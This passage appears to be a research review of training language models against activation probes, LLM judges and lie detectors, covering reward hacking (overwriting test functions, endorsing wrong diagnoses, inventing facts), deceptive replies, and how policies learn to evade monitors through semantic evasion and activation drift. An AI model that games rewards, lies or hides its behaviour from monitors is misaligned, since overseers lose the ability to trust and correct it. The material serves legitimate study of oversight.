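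With an adaptive probe, shifting all the activations lowers the loss only until the next refit. The reduction lasts if the model's replies become less harmful, or if harmful and harmless texts become harder to tell apart. The AUCs show little sign that the texts became harder to tell apart, so most of the lasting reduction seems to come from less harmful replies. However, the main test used existing labelled answers rather than answers written by the trained models. It shows that the models still process harmful text differently from harmless text, but it doesn't directly show that a new probe would catch any harmful replies they still produce.

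Libon and colleagues also trained against a more flexible detector, which transforms the activations with a small nonlinear network and then flags any text that crosses one of 16 linear boundaries. Training against this detector with repeated refitting lowered the harm scores to 0.01 for Mistral and 0.05 for Llama. When the detector was frozen, the scores were 0.67 and 0.63, which were worse than those with the frozen linear probe. In these results, refitting the detector mattered much more than making it more complex.

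Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of replies from the selected models trained with warm-retrained probes, so a low harm score doesn't mean that the models had learned to refuse. Some replies changed the subject, such as a dessert recipe in answer to a request about a bomb. Others looked like compliance but contained nothing usable, such as a hacking script with placeholders where the code should be. Many, particularly from Mistral, were broken text, such as a numbered list containing only the numbers. The penalty lowers the score of harmful replies but includes no example of a good one. The trained models refused at most 6% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so they hadn't become much more cautious in general.

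The new behaviour was also easy to undo. Libon and colleagues took a Llama model they had trained against the 16-boundary detector and fine-tuned it on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations. Its harm score rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The same fine-tuning raised the score of Llama with its original safety training only from 0.11 to 0.12. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that training against the detector had made only a small change to the weights, which further training easily overrode.

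Training for honesty gave cleaner results. The team trained Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, against adaptive probes for dishonesty. They tested it on 100 questions from the MASK benchmark, which first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to contradict itself. When a user demanded an article proving that Tyrannosaurus rex never existed, the original model made up a hoax and whistleblowers who had exposed it. A trained version replied that there was no credible evidence of a hoax. The share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with a linear probe, and to 70% and 75% with two detectors that had several boundaries. With only 100 questions, the differences among the three detectors could easily be due to chance. The answers remained coherent, and performance on general benchmarks didn't fall.

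New probes for dishonesty had AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99 on text like their training data, close to the original model's 0.99. On the MASK questions, the AUC was only 0.73 before training and about 0.7 afterwards, so the penalty improved honesty in a setting where the probes were mediocre detectors. Every run was short, at 30 steps for honesty and 50 for harmfulness, and Libon and colleagues leave open what stronger optimization would do.

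### Toxicity under two training methods

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, had earlier tested a frozen probe on a smaller model, a version of Gemma-3-1B without safety training. They generated replies to toxic online comments and labelled each reply with a separate text classifier. They then fitted linear probes to the activations averaged over each reply, using 500 replies for each probe.

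In the first experiment, they fine-tuned the model on 10,000 toxic comments and penalized the probe's probability:

loss = language-modelling loss + λ · p(h)

The two terms conflict, because the language-modelling loss rewards the model for predicting toxic text accurately, while the penalty rewards activations that the probe doesn't classify as toxic. A developer might want this combination when training on unfiltered social media posts, so that the model learns the information in them without adopting their tone. Before training, 22 of the model's replies to 100 test prompts were toxic. Fine-tuning raised this to 38 without the penalty and 35 with it, whether Wehner and Fritz used one probe or rotated among ten.

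In the second experiment, the probe only chose labels, so no gradient passed through it. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 prompts, and the probe picked the least toxic as the preferred reply and the most toxic as the rejected one. Wehner and Fritz then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. For comparison, they had the text classifier choose the pairs instead. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to between 11% and 15%.

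After each run, Wehner and Fritz checked three sets of probes: the ones used in the training, held-out probes that were fitted to the original model in the same way but not used in the training, and retrained probes fitted to the finished model.

| Training | Toxic replies | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
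| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| DPO, text classifier picks pairs | 11% | none used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe picks pairs | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes pick pairs | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

In the fine-tuning runs, the single training probe's AUC was about 0.03 lower with the penalty than without it, but a retrained probe had no such drop. Wehner and Fritz think the penalty mostly lowered all the scores without changing their order, so that resetting the threshold would restore much of the accuracy. That would be the same shift Libon and colleagues later observed. But AUC doesn't measure such a shift, and Wehner and Fritz don't report how many toxic replies the probes would have caught at their original thresholds.

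Increasing the penalty didn't reliably help either. In separate runs with ten probes, Wehner and Fritz raised λ from 1 to 1,000. When they averaged the probes' scores, the share of toxic replies rose from 36% to 38%. When they used the probes in turn, it fell from 37% to 34%, with a low of 32% in between. If the model can satisfy a frozen probe by shifting its activations, a heavier penalty may have no further effect on its replies. This form of penalty also has a small gradient when a probe is confident, which may have contributed. The results are too noisy to distinguish these explanations. Fine-tuning without a penalty produced 40% toxic replies in these runs and 38% in the main experiment, a difference nearly as large as the penalty's apparent benefit.

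Although Wehner and Fritz fitted all ten probes to the same model, the average cosine similarity between the probes' weights was only 0.25, an angle of about 75°. If two probes have weights of equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.25, a shift along one probe's weights that lowers its score by 2 lowers the other's by only 0.5. A held-out probe may therefore still catch replies that the training probe misses. Libon and colleagues report that their adaptive probes turned by up to about 90° during training, and take this as a sign that the direction of harmfulness had moved. But two probes for the same model can be 75° apart merely because they learned from different examples, so the angle alone is weak evidence of how far the model's activations have rotated.

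In the DPO runs, probes stayed more accurate when the pairs were chosen using a probe than when they were chosen using the text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO tends to preserve the features that the probe uses, because they distinguish the preferred replies from the rejected ones. That may be right, but they ran each condition with only one random seed and describe the results as noisy. The largest loss of accuracy in the study, to an AUC of 0.770 for retrained probes, occurred in a run that used no probe, so ordinary training can evidently reduce a probe's accuracy more than either of these methods did.

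The probe's survival under DPO is also weak evidence that models won't evade probes. The probe scored the replies before training began, using the original model's activations. Changing the activations afterwards could not alter a label or lower the loss through the probe, so training did not reward representation evasion. The model could still have learned semantic evasion if the probe had consistently missed some kind of toxic reply and labelled those replies as preferred.

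## Penalties that act only through the reward

A developer can run a probe on each response the model writes during reinforcement learning and lower the reward if the probe flags it. Wehner and Fritz's probe scored the replies for their DPO runs only once, before training. In reinforcement learning, the probe keeps scoring new responses on the current model's activations, so a change in the activations can raise the reward. But the training algorithm receives the penalty only as a number and doesn't differentiate the probe, so it can't calculate which change to the activations would lower the probe's score.

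### The policy gradient

Training tries to raise the average reward R over the responses y that the policy might write. If π(y) is the probability that the policy writes y, this average is

E[R(y)] = Σ π(y) · R(y)

If each response has a fixed reward, changing the model's weights affects only the probabilities, and the gradient is Σ R(y) · ∇π(y). Nobody can add this up over every possible response. But the rule for differentiating a logarithm gives ∇π(y) = π(y) · ∇log π(y), which turns the sum back into an average:

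∇E[R(y)] = Σ π(y) · R(y) · ∇log π(y) = E[R(y) · ∇log π(y)]

The algorithm can estimate this average from a sample of responses. For each response y, ∇log π(y) is the direction to move the weights to make y more likely, and the reward determines how far to move them. *DiCE* (2018), a paper on estimating gradients, gives this method for cases where the gradient of the reward is unavailable or doesn't exist, such as when the reward comes from running a program against tests.

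When a probe reads the policy's own activations h, the reward for a given response is no longer fixed, because new weights produce new activations. The exact gradient then has two parts:

∇E[R(y, h)] = E[R(y, h) · ∇log π(y)] + E[∇R(y, h)]

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) derives this split for a much wider class of problems. Only the second part passes through the probe, and training on the reward alone leaves it out. With an all-or-nothing penalty, that part would be zero almost everywhere anyway, since a tiny change in the activations rarely moves a response across the threshold.

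### Why the activations change anyway

A model's word choices depend on its activations, so an update that makes some words more likely will usually change the activations as well. Suppose the model starts with a polite phrase with probability 1/(1 + eʰ), where h is a single activation, and the probe's score rises with h. At h = 1.5, the model starts with a polite phrase 18% of the time. If polite responses are penalized less often, training will make them more likely, possibly by lowering h. Lowering h to 0.5 raises the probability to 38%. The probe then gives a lower score even to text that the model wrote before the change, although no gradient has passed through the probe.

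Whether such changes defeat a probe depends partly on the probe's design. In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner (2025) found that some probe designs lost accuracy when models were trained against them in this way, while others remained accurate.

### Three tasks with a loophole

The most detailed study of penalties in ordinary training is by Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They built three tasks in which Qwen3-4B, a small open model, begins to reward hack without any prompting or preparatory training:

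| Task | Reward | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Solve medium and hard programming problems | 3 for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | The response can replace the function that runs the tests |
| Answer a patient whose question suggests a right or wrong diagnosis | 1 for agreeing with a physician's answer, otherwise 0.5 for agreeing with the patient | Agree with the patient's wrong suggestion |
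| Write a one-paragraph biography | Accuracy, quality and detail, with detail counted twice | Invent facts |

They trained the model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares responses to the same prompt. At each step, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 16 prompts. GRPO replaces R(y) in the policy gradient with the response's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

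A response therefore becomes more likely only if it gets a higher reward than the others in its group. The KL penalty was weak (β = 0.001). Training lasted 400 steps, or 200 for the biographies, and the model answered without written reasoning. Wong and colleagues repeated each experiment with ten random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training data.

Most of their experiments use the programming task. They counted a run as hacked if hacks came to outnumber correct solutions, or if the share of correct solutions fell below half the original model's. Without a monitor, all ten runs counted as hacked.

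They then subtracted 3 points, the full reward for a correct solution, whenever a monitor flagged a response. One monitor was a frozen probe, built to a design by Kramár and colleagues and trained beforehand on other datasets about deception, flattery and deliberate underperformance. The other was a judge, the larger language model Qwen3 235B, which was given a general description of reward hacking that didn't mention the loophole. With either monitor, the model hacked in most runs. It solved slightly more problems than the original model after training with the judge, and slightly fewer after training with the probe. Models trained without the loophole did much better.

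### Semantic evasion came first

Wong and colleagues tracked semantic evasion through the hacks that the probe missed even on the original model's activations, and representation evasion through drift.

In every run with the probe penalty, the model first learned hacks that the probe already failed to detect. Drift appeared only after hacking had become common. Testing only the finished model would have revealed both but not which came first. The policy gradient plausibly explains this order, because training can immediately reinforce hacks that the probe misses from the start, whereas drift has to build up as a by-product of many updates.

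The drift was mostly confined to the part of the network the probe read. The penalized probe read layer 22 of 36, and Wong and colleagues had fitted probes to four other layers using the same data. Scores fell at layer 22, fell somewhat at layer 18, didn't change at layer 9, and rose slightly at layers 27 and 35. A probe on a later layer might therefore serve as a held-out detector for this kind of drift, though it could still fail on the same kinds of text as the penalized probe.

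### Probes trained on the hack itself

Wong and colleagues also trained an in-domain probe, one that learned from examples of the hack it was meant to catch. They collected responses from the original model and from three unmonitored runs that had learned to hack. On held-out examples, this probe had an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.84 for the out-of-domain probe that had learned from other datasets. They used it as a penalty in new runs with the same three seeds and with the seven other seeds. It suppressed hacking in both groups, but the drift was very different:

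| Probe used for the penalty | Seeds | Average drift (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-domain | All ten | −0.24 (−0.37 to −0.12) |
| In-domain | The three that supplied its training data | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) |
| In-domain | The seven others | −0.32 (−0.36 to −0.27) |

The scores range from 0 to 1, so a drift of −0.32 is large. Wong and colleagues conclude that a probe has to match a training run very closely to prevent evasion completely. Only three runs support the result for repeated seeds. Even if it holds, a developer would have to finish a run, train a probe on its hacks and start again with the same seed to use it. Wong and colleagues think this would take too much computing power in most commercial training.

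Drift can make a probe worse at detecting hacks even when the model never hacks, as happened in one run with a very sensitive version of the out-of-domain probe. The probe initially flagged about 60% of responses, all of them wrongly. Honest responses earned more reward if the probe gave them lower scores, and over 400 steps the flags almost disappeared. The training would have looked like a complete success to anyone who saw only the responses. But when Wong and colleagues tested the probe on a stored set of hacks, its true positive rate had fallen from 89% to 48%. If the model had started to hack later, the probe would probably have missed about half of the hacks.

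The choice of training data for the probe also helps explain a more encouraging result from December 2025, when the same researchers published a first benchmark on a version of the programming task. A penalty from a probe that classified only 80% of responses correctly during training kept hacking at 0%. A simulated monitor with random errors was 90% accurate but did worse, with hacking in one run in three. In the November 2026 paper, random errors instead did less harm than a real probe's errors.

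The December probe was a simple logistic regression, but it was trained on hacks by models that had already discovered the loophole. That made it an in-domain probe, like the November probe that suppressed hacking. The November probe that failed had not been trained on any examples of the loophole. The December benchmark also used only three seeds and 200 steps. Models usually took 80 to 100 steps to discover the loophole, which left little time for evasion to develop. The benchmark's results cover hacking and accuracy but not drift, so they could have missed hidden drift like that in the November runs.

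### Random errors and errors a model can learn

Wong and colleagues simulated less accurate monitors by flipping some of the true labels at random. A model can't learn to trigger or avoid a random error, because nothing about the response predicts it. At 70% and 90% accuracy, the simulated monitors suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training.

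Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do when a checker provides the whole reward. Let TPR be the share of correct answers it accepts, FPR the share of wrong answers it accepts, and J = TPR − FPR. If p is the share of wrong answers that the model gives to a prompt, then under GRPO

rate of change of p = −η · (J / σ) · p² · (1 − p)²

where η depends on the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Only J can change the sign. If it is positive, wrong answers die out, and more errors merely slow this down. If it is negative, wrong answers take over. Experiments on Python problems found the predicted change of direction at J = 0.

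*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that in practice random errors also lower final accuracy when training has a fixed length or a KL penalty. In one of the studies, a Llama model collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, even though J was still 0.4.

Errors with a pattern can do far more damage. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals with a checker that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it at the start of mostly correct working, and accuracy stopped improving at a mediocre level. When the word was "python", they wrote code-like text with a made-up result. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% and 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a correct checker. Egashira and colleagues found that accuracy can collapse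 even when the checker makes very few errors at first, because the model learns to produce the responses that the checker wrongly accepts. Testing the checker before training would therefore have given little warning.

### What hacking pays

In the programming task, the monitor provides only part of the reward, and the faulty tests pay the model for hacking. Wong and colleagues calculated what the two strategies earn on average when a monitor with random errors is 90% accurate. A successful hack earns 3.5 points and loses 3 whenever the monitor catches it:

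hacking: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

At the time hacking usually breaks out, an honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time. It earns 3.5 points if it succeeds and 0.5 if it only compiles, and the monitor wrongly penalizes one attempt in ten:

trying: 0.35 × 3.5 + 0.65 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

(Wong and colleagues describe the wrongful penalties as falling on correct attempts, but the sum comes to 1.25 only if failed attempts receive them as well.) Trying therefore pays better. The same sum, with the error rates that they measured for the real monitors before training, gives:

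| Monitor | TPR | FPR | Hacking earns | Trying earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 3.50 | 1.55 |
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Out-of-domain probe, 76% accurate | 0.51 | 0.10 | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| Qwen3 235B judge, 86% accurate | 0.67 | 0.04 | 1.48 | 1.45 |

The probe could have failed even if the model never learned to evade it, because the probe missed so many hacks that, from the start, hacking earned more reward than trying to solve the task. The judge provides better evidence that the pattern of errors matters. At first, hacking and trying earned almost the same reward under the judge, while hacking earned much more than trying under the 70% monitor. Yet the 70% monitor did at least as well in training. Its error rates stayed constant, whereas the judge missed more hacks as the model adapted,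 which increased the reward for hacking.

If the penalty is w times the reward for a correct solution, the sums reduce to a simple rule. Trying pays better than hacking when

w · (TPR − FPR) > 1 − share of honest attempts that succeed

With w = 1 and a success rate of 35%, TPR − FPR has to exceed 0.65. In Rad and colleagues' model, the difference only has to exceed zero, because nothing else in that model rewards wrong answers.

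The rule implies that hacking should be less attractive when problems are easier, and Wong and colleagues found this to be the case. They compared problem sets on which the original model solved 20%, 38% and 49% of the problems. Without a monitor, the model hacked in every run on the hardest set but in only 60% of runs on the easiest, where hacking also began about 70 steps later. Extending the runs on the easiest set from 400 to 800 steps made no significant difference, so the easier problems didn't merely delay hacking.

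Expected rewards can't fully explain this, since without a monitor a hack always scores at least as high as an honest attempt. It probably also matters that GRPO compares each attempt with others in its group. If most honest attempts at a problem already earn 3.5 points, a hack that earns 3.5 is hardly above the group's average, so training reinforces it only weakly.

### How strong the penalty should be

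Wong and colleagues measured a monitor's strength by dividing its average penalty by the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps, before hacking emerges. They varied the size of the penalty, the threshold, and whether the penalty was all-or-nothing or rose with the monitor's score. Stronger monitors led to less hacking (a correlation of −0.65) but also to more drift in runs with probes (−0.24). The second correlation is weak, since strength accounts for only about 6% of the variation in drift, compared with about 42% for hacking.

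Penalties of half the reward for a correct solution didn't reduce hacking. The model learned to hack despite them, without having to evade the monitor first. The rule for expected rewards predicts this. With w = 0.5 and a success rate of 35%, TPR − FPR would have to exceed 1.3 for the penalty to discourage hacking, and even a perfect monitor reaches only 1. Strict thresholds also failed. When Wong and colleagues set the out-of-domain probe to a 1% false positive rate on its own validation data, it caught only 13% of hacks in the programming task.

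A very strong penalty caused a different failure. When the penalty rose with the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct solution, the model stopped solving problems in 40% of runs. It typically wrote a few lines of valid code without attempting the task. Such penalties reduce the reward of nearly every response, including honest ones, so in a group with few correct solutions, a useless response with a low probe score can earn an above-average reward. In the runs with probes where the model stopped solving problems, the average drift was −0.62, about twice that of the in-domain probe on new seeds.

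In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) took 60 pairs of sentences, each with one sentence about taking an illegitimate shortcut and one about doing the job properly. They averaged the differences between a model's activations on the two sentences and scored responses along the resulting direction. They reduced a response's reward only if its score was above the average for its group, rather than above a fixed threshold. Lowering every score by the same amount, which defeats a fixed threshold, would not change this penalty.

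In a programming task with a similar loophole, the method reduced hacking by Qwen3-4B from 79% of responses to 18%, and the share of test problems it solved rose from 11.5% to 20.1%. With another small model, Phi-4-mini, hacking fell from 99.9% to 24.9% with the method and to 31.6% when a language-model judge supplied the penalty instead. Wu and Tang checked whether reinforcement learning moves the direction for shortcuts. After ordinary training, with or without the loophole, the direction's cosine similarity to the original was at least 0.99. But they didn't repeat the check after training with the penalty, so the remaining hacks may include some that the original direction no longer detects.

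### Dropping flagged responses

Screening means dropping flagged responses from training instead of penalizing them. Suppose the model writes four responses to a problem: a correct solution, a failed honest attempt, a hack that the probe flags and a hack that it misses. Their advantages under GRPO are:

| Response | Reward with penalty | Advantage with penalty | Advantage with screening |
|---|---|---|---|
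| Correct solution | 3.5 | +1 | +0.71 |
| Failed attempt | 0.5 | −1 | −1.41 |
| Flagged hack | 0.5 | −1 | none |
| Missed hack | 3.5 | +1 | +0.71 |

With a penalty, training makes the missed hack more likely and the flagged one less likely, so it reinforces whatever distinguishes the missed hack from the flagged one. With screening, the flagged hack has no effect on the update, but training still makes the missed hack more likely, so semantic evasion remains possible.

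Wong and colleagues' results fit this example. Screening eliminated representation drift when used with probes, but some runs still hacked through semantic evasion. It brought no benefit when used with judges.

When Wong and colleagues dropped every true hack from training, four of ten runs still hacked. They had defined a hack as a response that replaces the tests and doesn't solve the problem, so the model could still earn rewards for correct solutions that also replaced the tests. Nothing discouraged replacing the tests, so the model made a habit of it and then began to hack. In the December benchmark, with three seeds and 200 steps, the same kind of screening had held hacking to 0.9% of responses, which made it look nearly sufficient. A more sensitive monitor may work better here than a perfect one, because it also removes many of the correct solutions that replace the tests.

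### Judges that took no part in training

A developer who worries that a model is learning to fool one judge might check its responses with another. Wong and colleagues tested this on the first three runs with the Qwen3 235B judge, whose accuracy fell by 43% during training. When three language models that had played no part in those runs judged the same responses, accuracy fell by 34% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 33% for Kimi K2.5 and 30% for GLM 5.1. The confidence intervals are wide (from 12% to 48% for GLM 5.1), but none includes zero.

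The policy had received no feedback from these three judges, so they must share some weaknesses with the one it trained against. The responses that fooled Qwen3 235B had been made to look more legitimate, and this seems to have worked on the other judges too. Wong and colleagues add that stronger judges or better prompts might have avoided the problem. But judges often make correlated errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models provides only about as much information as two independent votes. A held-out judge is therefore a weaker check than its separate development suggests, and agreement among several judges is weaker evidence than it appears.

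The judges' accuracy before training poorly predicted how well they worked as monitors. GLM 5.1 had judged 85.2% of a set of test responses correctly, and Qwen3 235B 85.7%. But models trained with GLM 5.1 as the monitor solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training, though Wong and colleagues want to test more judges before relying on this. Letting the judges reason before scoring made Qwen3 235B more accurate by the end of training and GLM 5.1 less accurate.

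### Trying the improvements on other tasks

Wong and colleagues then applied what they had learned to the medical and biography tasks. They lowered the monitors' thresholds to catch more hacks and replaced some of the hardest training examples with easier ones. They also used screening when the monitor was a probe and stronger judging when it was a judge.

In the medical task, the first version of the probe had not reduced hacking. The improved version reduced it by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of models trained without the loophole, and lowered performance by only 1.2 points. The improved judge reduced hacking by 23.2 points with no loss of performance. The probe worked despite being a poor detector. At the threshold the researchers used, it flagged 75% of hacks but also 48% of other responses, so training discarded nearly half of the acceptable answers. They also chose this threshold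 using data from the medical task, which a developer who doesn't know the loophole couldn't do.

On the biography task, the improved judge reduced hacking by 86.2 points, while the first version had no effect. Without a monitor, 11% of the claims in the trained model's biographies were correct, and the improved judge raised this to 32%. That is better than the original model's 23%, but well short of the 49% the model reached when the reward didn't overvalue detail.

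The improved probe reduced hacking in the biographies by only 9 points. It had caught 68% of the hacks in its test data but only about 30% of those that emerged during training. The easier examples and the screening made its results slightly worse. Screening can prevent a model from learning to hide its hacks from a probe, but it can't help much if the probe already misses most of them.

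## Lie detectors that label the training data

A developer can also use a probe before reinforcement learning begins to decide which responses in the training data need a careful check. Developers commonly train chatbots on preference data, in which labellers compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A labeller who can't tell that a response is false may prefer it to an honest one. In the talk *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, Cundy points out that a deceptive model can claim to have solved problems it can't solve, and that checking one coding session in detail could cost thousands of dollars.

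Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested a cheaper method called SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors). A lie detector scores every response. Expensive labellers, who recognise lies, review the responses it flags. The rest go to cheap labellers, who prefer a lie they don't recognise to the truth. Telling a single group of labellers which responses were flagged would have the same effect, because they would check those responses more closely.

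### From 65,000 conversations to a trained policy

Cundy and Gleave used language models to write DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 conversations. Each contains background facts for an AI assistant, a user's question, and two possible replies, one truthful and one deceptive. In one conversation, a chief financial officer has heard rumours about an app's recommendations, and the background facts include a log of the app recommending unsuitable content to minors. The truthful reply reports the incident, while the deceptive one denies that anything unusual happened.

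The lie detector is a logistic regression on the activations of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, taken at the middle layer and the last token of the reply. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 2,925 conversations and used another 325 to set the threshold. Its AUC was 0.993. In the main experiments they varied only the threshold, which gave TPRs from about 35% to 99.8%, so a higher TPR in these results means a more sensitive setting of the same probe. False alarms only cost money here, because an expensive labeller who reviews an honest reply still approves of it.

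The labellers were simulated. Each reply received a reward, and the difference between the two rewards set the chance that the lie would be marked as preferred:

P(lie preferred) = exp(reward of lie) / [exp(reward of lie) + exp(reward of truth)]

| Detector's verdict on the lie | Reward of lie | Reward of truth | Chance that the lie is preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| Caught | −1 | 1 | 12% |

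(Cundy and Gleave give the last figure as 5%, but their rewards imply 12%. This agrees with *Avoiding AI Deception*, a summary from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, where they work.)

They fine-tuned the model on the preferred replies to get a reference model, then continued training with either DPO or GRPO. DPO trained the policy directly on the labelled pairs. For GRPO, they first used the pairs to train a reward model, a network that predicts which replies labellers will like, and then trained the policy to write replies that score well on it. They used another language model, GPT-4o, to classify whether the policy's replies to new questions were deceptive, and its classifications agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

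### What a liar earns

Suppose a policy lies without adapting to the detector, so that the detector catches its lies with probability p. The average reward for lying is

−1 · p + 2 · (1 − p) = 2 − 3p

The truth always earns a reward of 1, so lying has a higher expected reward only if p, the share of lies the detector catches, is below one third. The reward model learns from noisy labels instead of these rewards, but this raises the limit only slightly, since lies win more than half of the labelled pairs only if the detector catches fewer than 38% of them. At almost every threshold Cundy and Gleave tried, the detector caught more lies than either limit, so a policy that didn't adapt should have learned to tell the truth at nearly all of them.

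Random spot checks would also have made lying unprofitable on this dataset. At a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%, SOLiD needs about 54,600 expensive labels for 120,000 replies, including those used to train the detector. Using that many expensive labels on random replies would catch 45.5% of lies, and lying would earn 0.64. (Cundy and Gleave print lower figures for random checks, but their formula gives this one.) A policy also can't learn to evade a random check, just as it can't learn to trigger or avoid a monitor's random errors.

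The detector becomes useful when lies are rare. If only one reply in ten is a lie and the developer trains a rougher detector on 300 examples, SOLiD needs about 18,000 expensive labels. Assigning the same number of labels at random would catch 15% of lies, and the average reward for a lie would be 1.55. With the detector, the average is still −0.4, provided the policy doesn't learn to evade detection.

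### Where the policies began to lie

Under GRPO, the policies learned to evade the detector. When its true positive rate was 60 to 70%, they lied in more than 85% of their replies. Deception fell steeply as the rate rose further, and above 80% they lied in less than a quarter of replies. The original Llama model lied in 22% of its replies, often when the background facts described an assistant being forced to lie.

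Cundy and Gleave describe three policies in more detail, using 100 questions. The table sets their results beside what the payoff formula and the labels would suggest:

| Training | Detector's TPR | Reward for lying without adapting | Training pairs won by the lie | Policy's replies that were lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 15% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 38% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 23% | 15% |

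In the second row, labellers preferred the truthful response in most training pairs, but the policy still lied almost all the time. When Cundy and Gleave tested policies at the threshold they had used for labelling, the detector missed nearly all of the GRPO policies' lies.

### Evasion, the reward model and lies the detector already missed

A policy can choose which lies to tell. If it tells only lies that the detector misses, lying earns 2 and beats telling the truth at any TPR below 100%. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that their setup never removes the incentive to lie. By the payoff calculation, a policy that doesn't adapt to the detector should stop lying once the TPR passes one third, while one that adapts perfectly should never stop. The actual policies switched from lying to honesty at a TPR of about 70 to 75%, and the reward model helps explain why.

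During GRPO, the policy doesn't receive the detector's output. It can find the detector's misses only if the reward model has learned to recognise them from the labelled pairs. With 58,500 pairs, a TPR of 70% leaves about 17,500 lies undetected, while a TPR of 99% leaves fewer than 600. Cundy and Gleave think that at high TPRs the reward model has too few examples to learn what distinguishes a missed lie from a caught one, so the policy stays honest.

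They tested this by training a better-informed reward model on the actual rewards, which show whether the detector caught each lie. Policies trained with it became honest only above a TPR of about 75%, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model. Elsewhere in the paper, they put the ordinary model's threshold at 70 to 75%, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The more accurate reward model made the policy more deceptive, which suggests that the ordinary model's errors were limiting deception.

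This doesn't explain why the policies changed so abruptly. As the TPR fell from 88% to 70%, the share of missed lies that the better-informed reward model recognised rose from about 35% to 55%, while the policy's deception rate jumped from about 25% to 90%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the rise in recognised lies alone could cause the jump in deception. But the two needn't be proportional, because once the reward model scores even one common style of lie above the truth, GRPO can keep reinforcing that style until it dominates the policy's responses.

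The reward model could also have encouraged deception by overrating lies in general, including those the detector would catch. That probably wasn't the main cause, because if it were, the detector should have caught many of the policies' lies.

The detector may also have been bad, even before training, at catching lies that a model tells without being instructed to. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, compared lies that models told after an instruction to deceive with lies they told without one. At the threshold in use, the detector flagged only 9% of the uninstructed lies from the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 2% of those from a 70-billion-parameter version. At a detection rate of 9%, lying earns an average reward of 1.73, so even a policy that had never adapted to the detector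 would earn more by lying than by telling the truth. Many of these lies were subtle, and some disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful reply did. Still, the TPRs in the 2025 experiment were measured on lies written for the dataset, so they may overstate how many of the policy's own lies the detector would have caught before training.

Neither study used the detector's verdicts directly as the reward, which would have removed the reward model from the comparison. Their results therefore don't show exactly how much each of these causes contributed to the gap between one third and 70%. Nearly all the lies evaded the detector at the training threshold, which shows that training mostly reinforced lies the detector missed, but the policy may have found some of them with little searching.

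### Exploration and fixed examples

DPO policies lied much less. At realistic TPRs their deception rates stayed below 25%, and even with the least sensitive detectors they never exceeded 65%. The rate rose gradually as the TPR fell, roughly following the share of training pairs in which the lie was preferred. Cundy and Gleave take this as a sign that DPO policies learned how often labellers preferred lies, but mostly failed to learn which lies the detector would miss.

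Under GRPO, the policy samples eight replies to each question, and training can reinforce any lie that happens to score well. DPO uses one fixed pair of replies for each question, and the policy generates nothing during training. With only one pair, it is hard to tell whether the lie was preferred because of its wording, its subject or chance.

Exploration is a plausible explanation for the difference, but the comparison changed other things too. GRPO relies on a reward model that may generalise in unexpected ways to new replies, while DPO has no separate reward model. An experiment could isolate exploration by collecting new pairs of replies from the policy as it changes, having the detector and labellers judge them, and training on them with DPO.

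Cundy and Gleave fixed the labels before training, as Wehner and Fritz did for their DPO runs, so a policy couldn't gain by changing its activations. Under GRPO, the policy still learned what kind of text the detector failed to flag.

### The KL penalty at two thresholds

Cundy and Gleave also varied β, the size of the KL penalty in GRPO. With the detector set to a TPR of about 68%, deception peaked at 95% when the penalty was weak and fell to as low as 25% at β = 0.5. At a TPR of about 91%, β made much less difference.

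A simple calculation shows how the penalty can do this. If training finds the best policy under a KL penalty, that policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by exp(reward / β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose the reference model tells an evasive lie 5% of the time and the truth otherwise, and that the reward model scores the lie 1 point higher. The odds of lying start at 1 to 19 and become

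odds of lying = (1/19) × exp(1/β)

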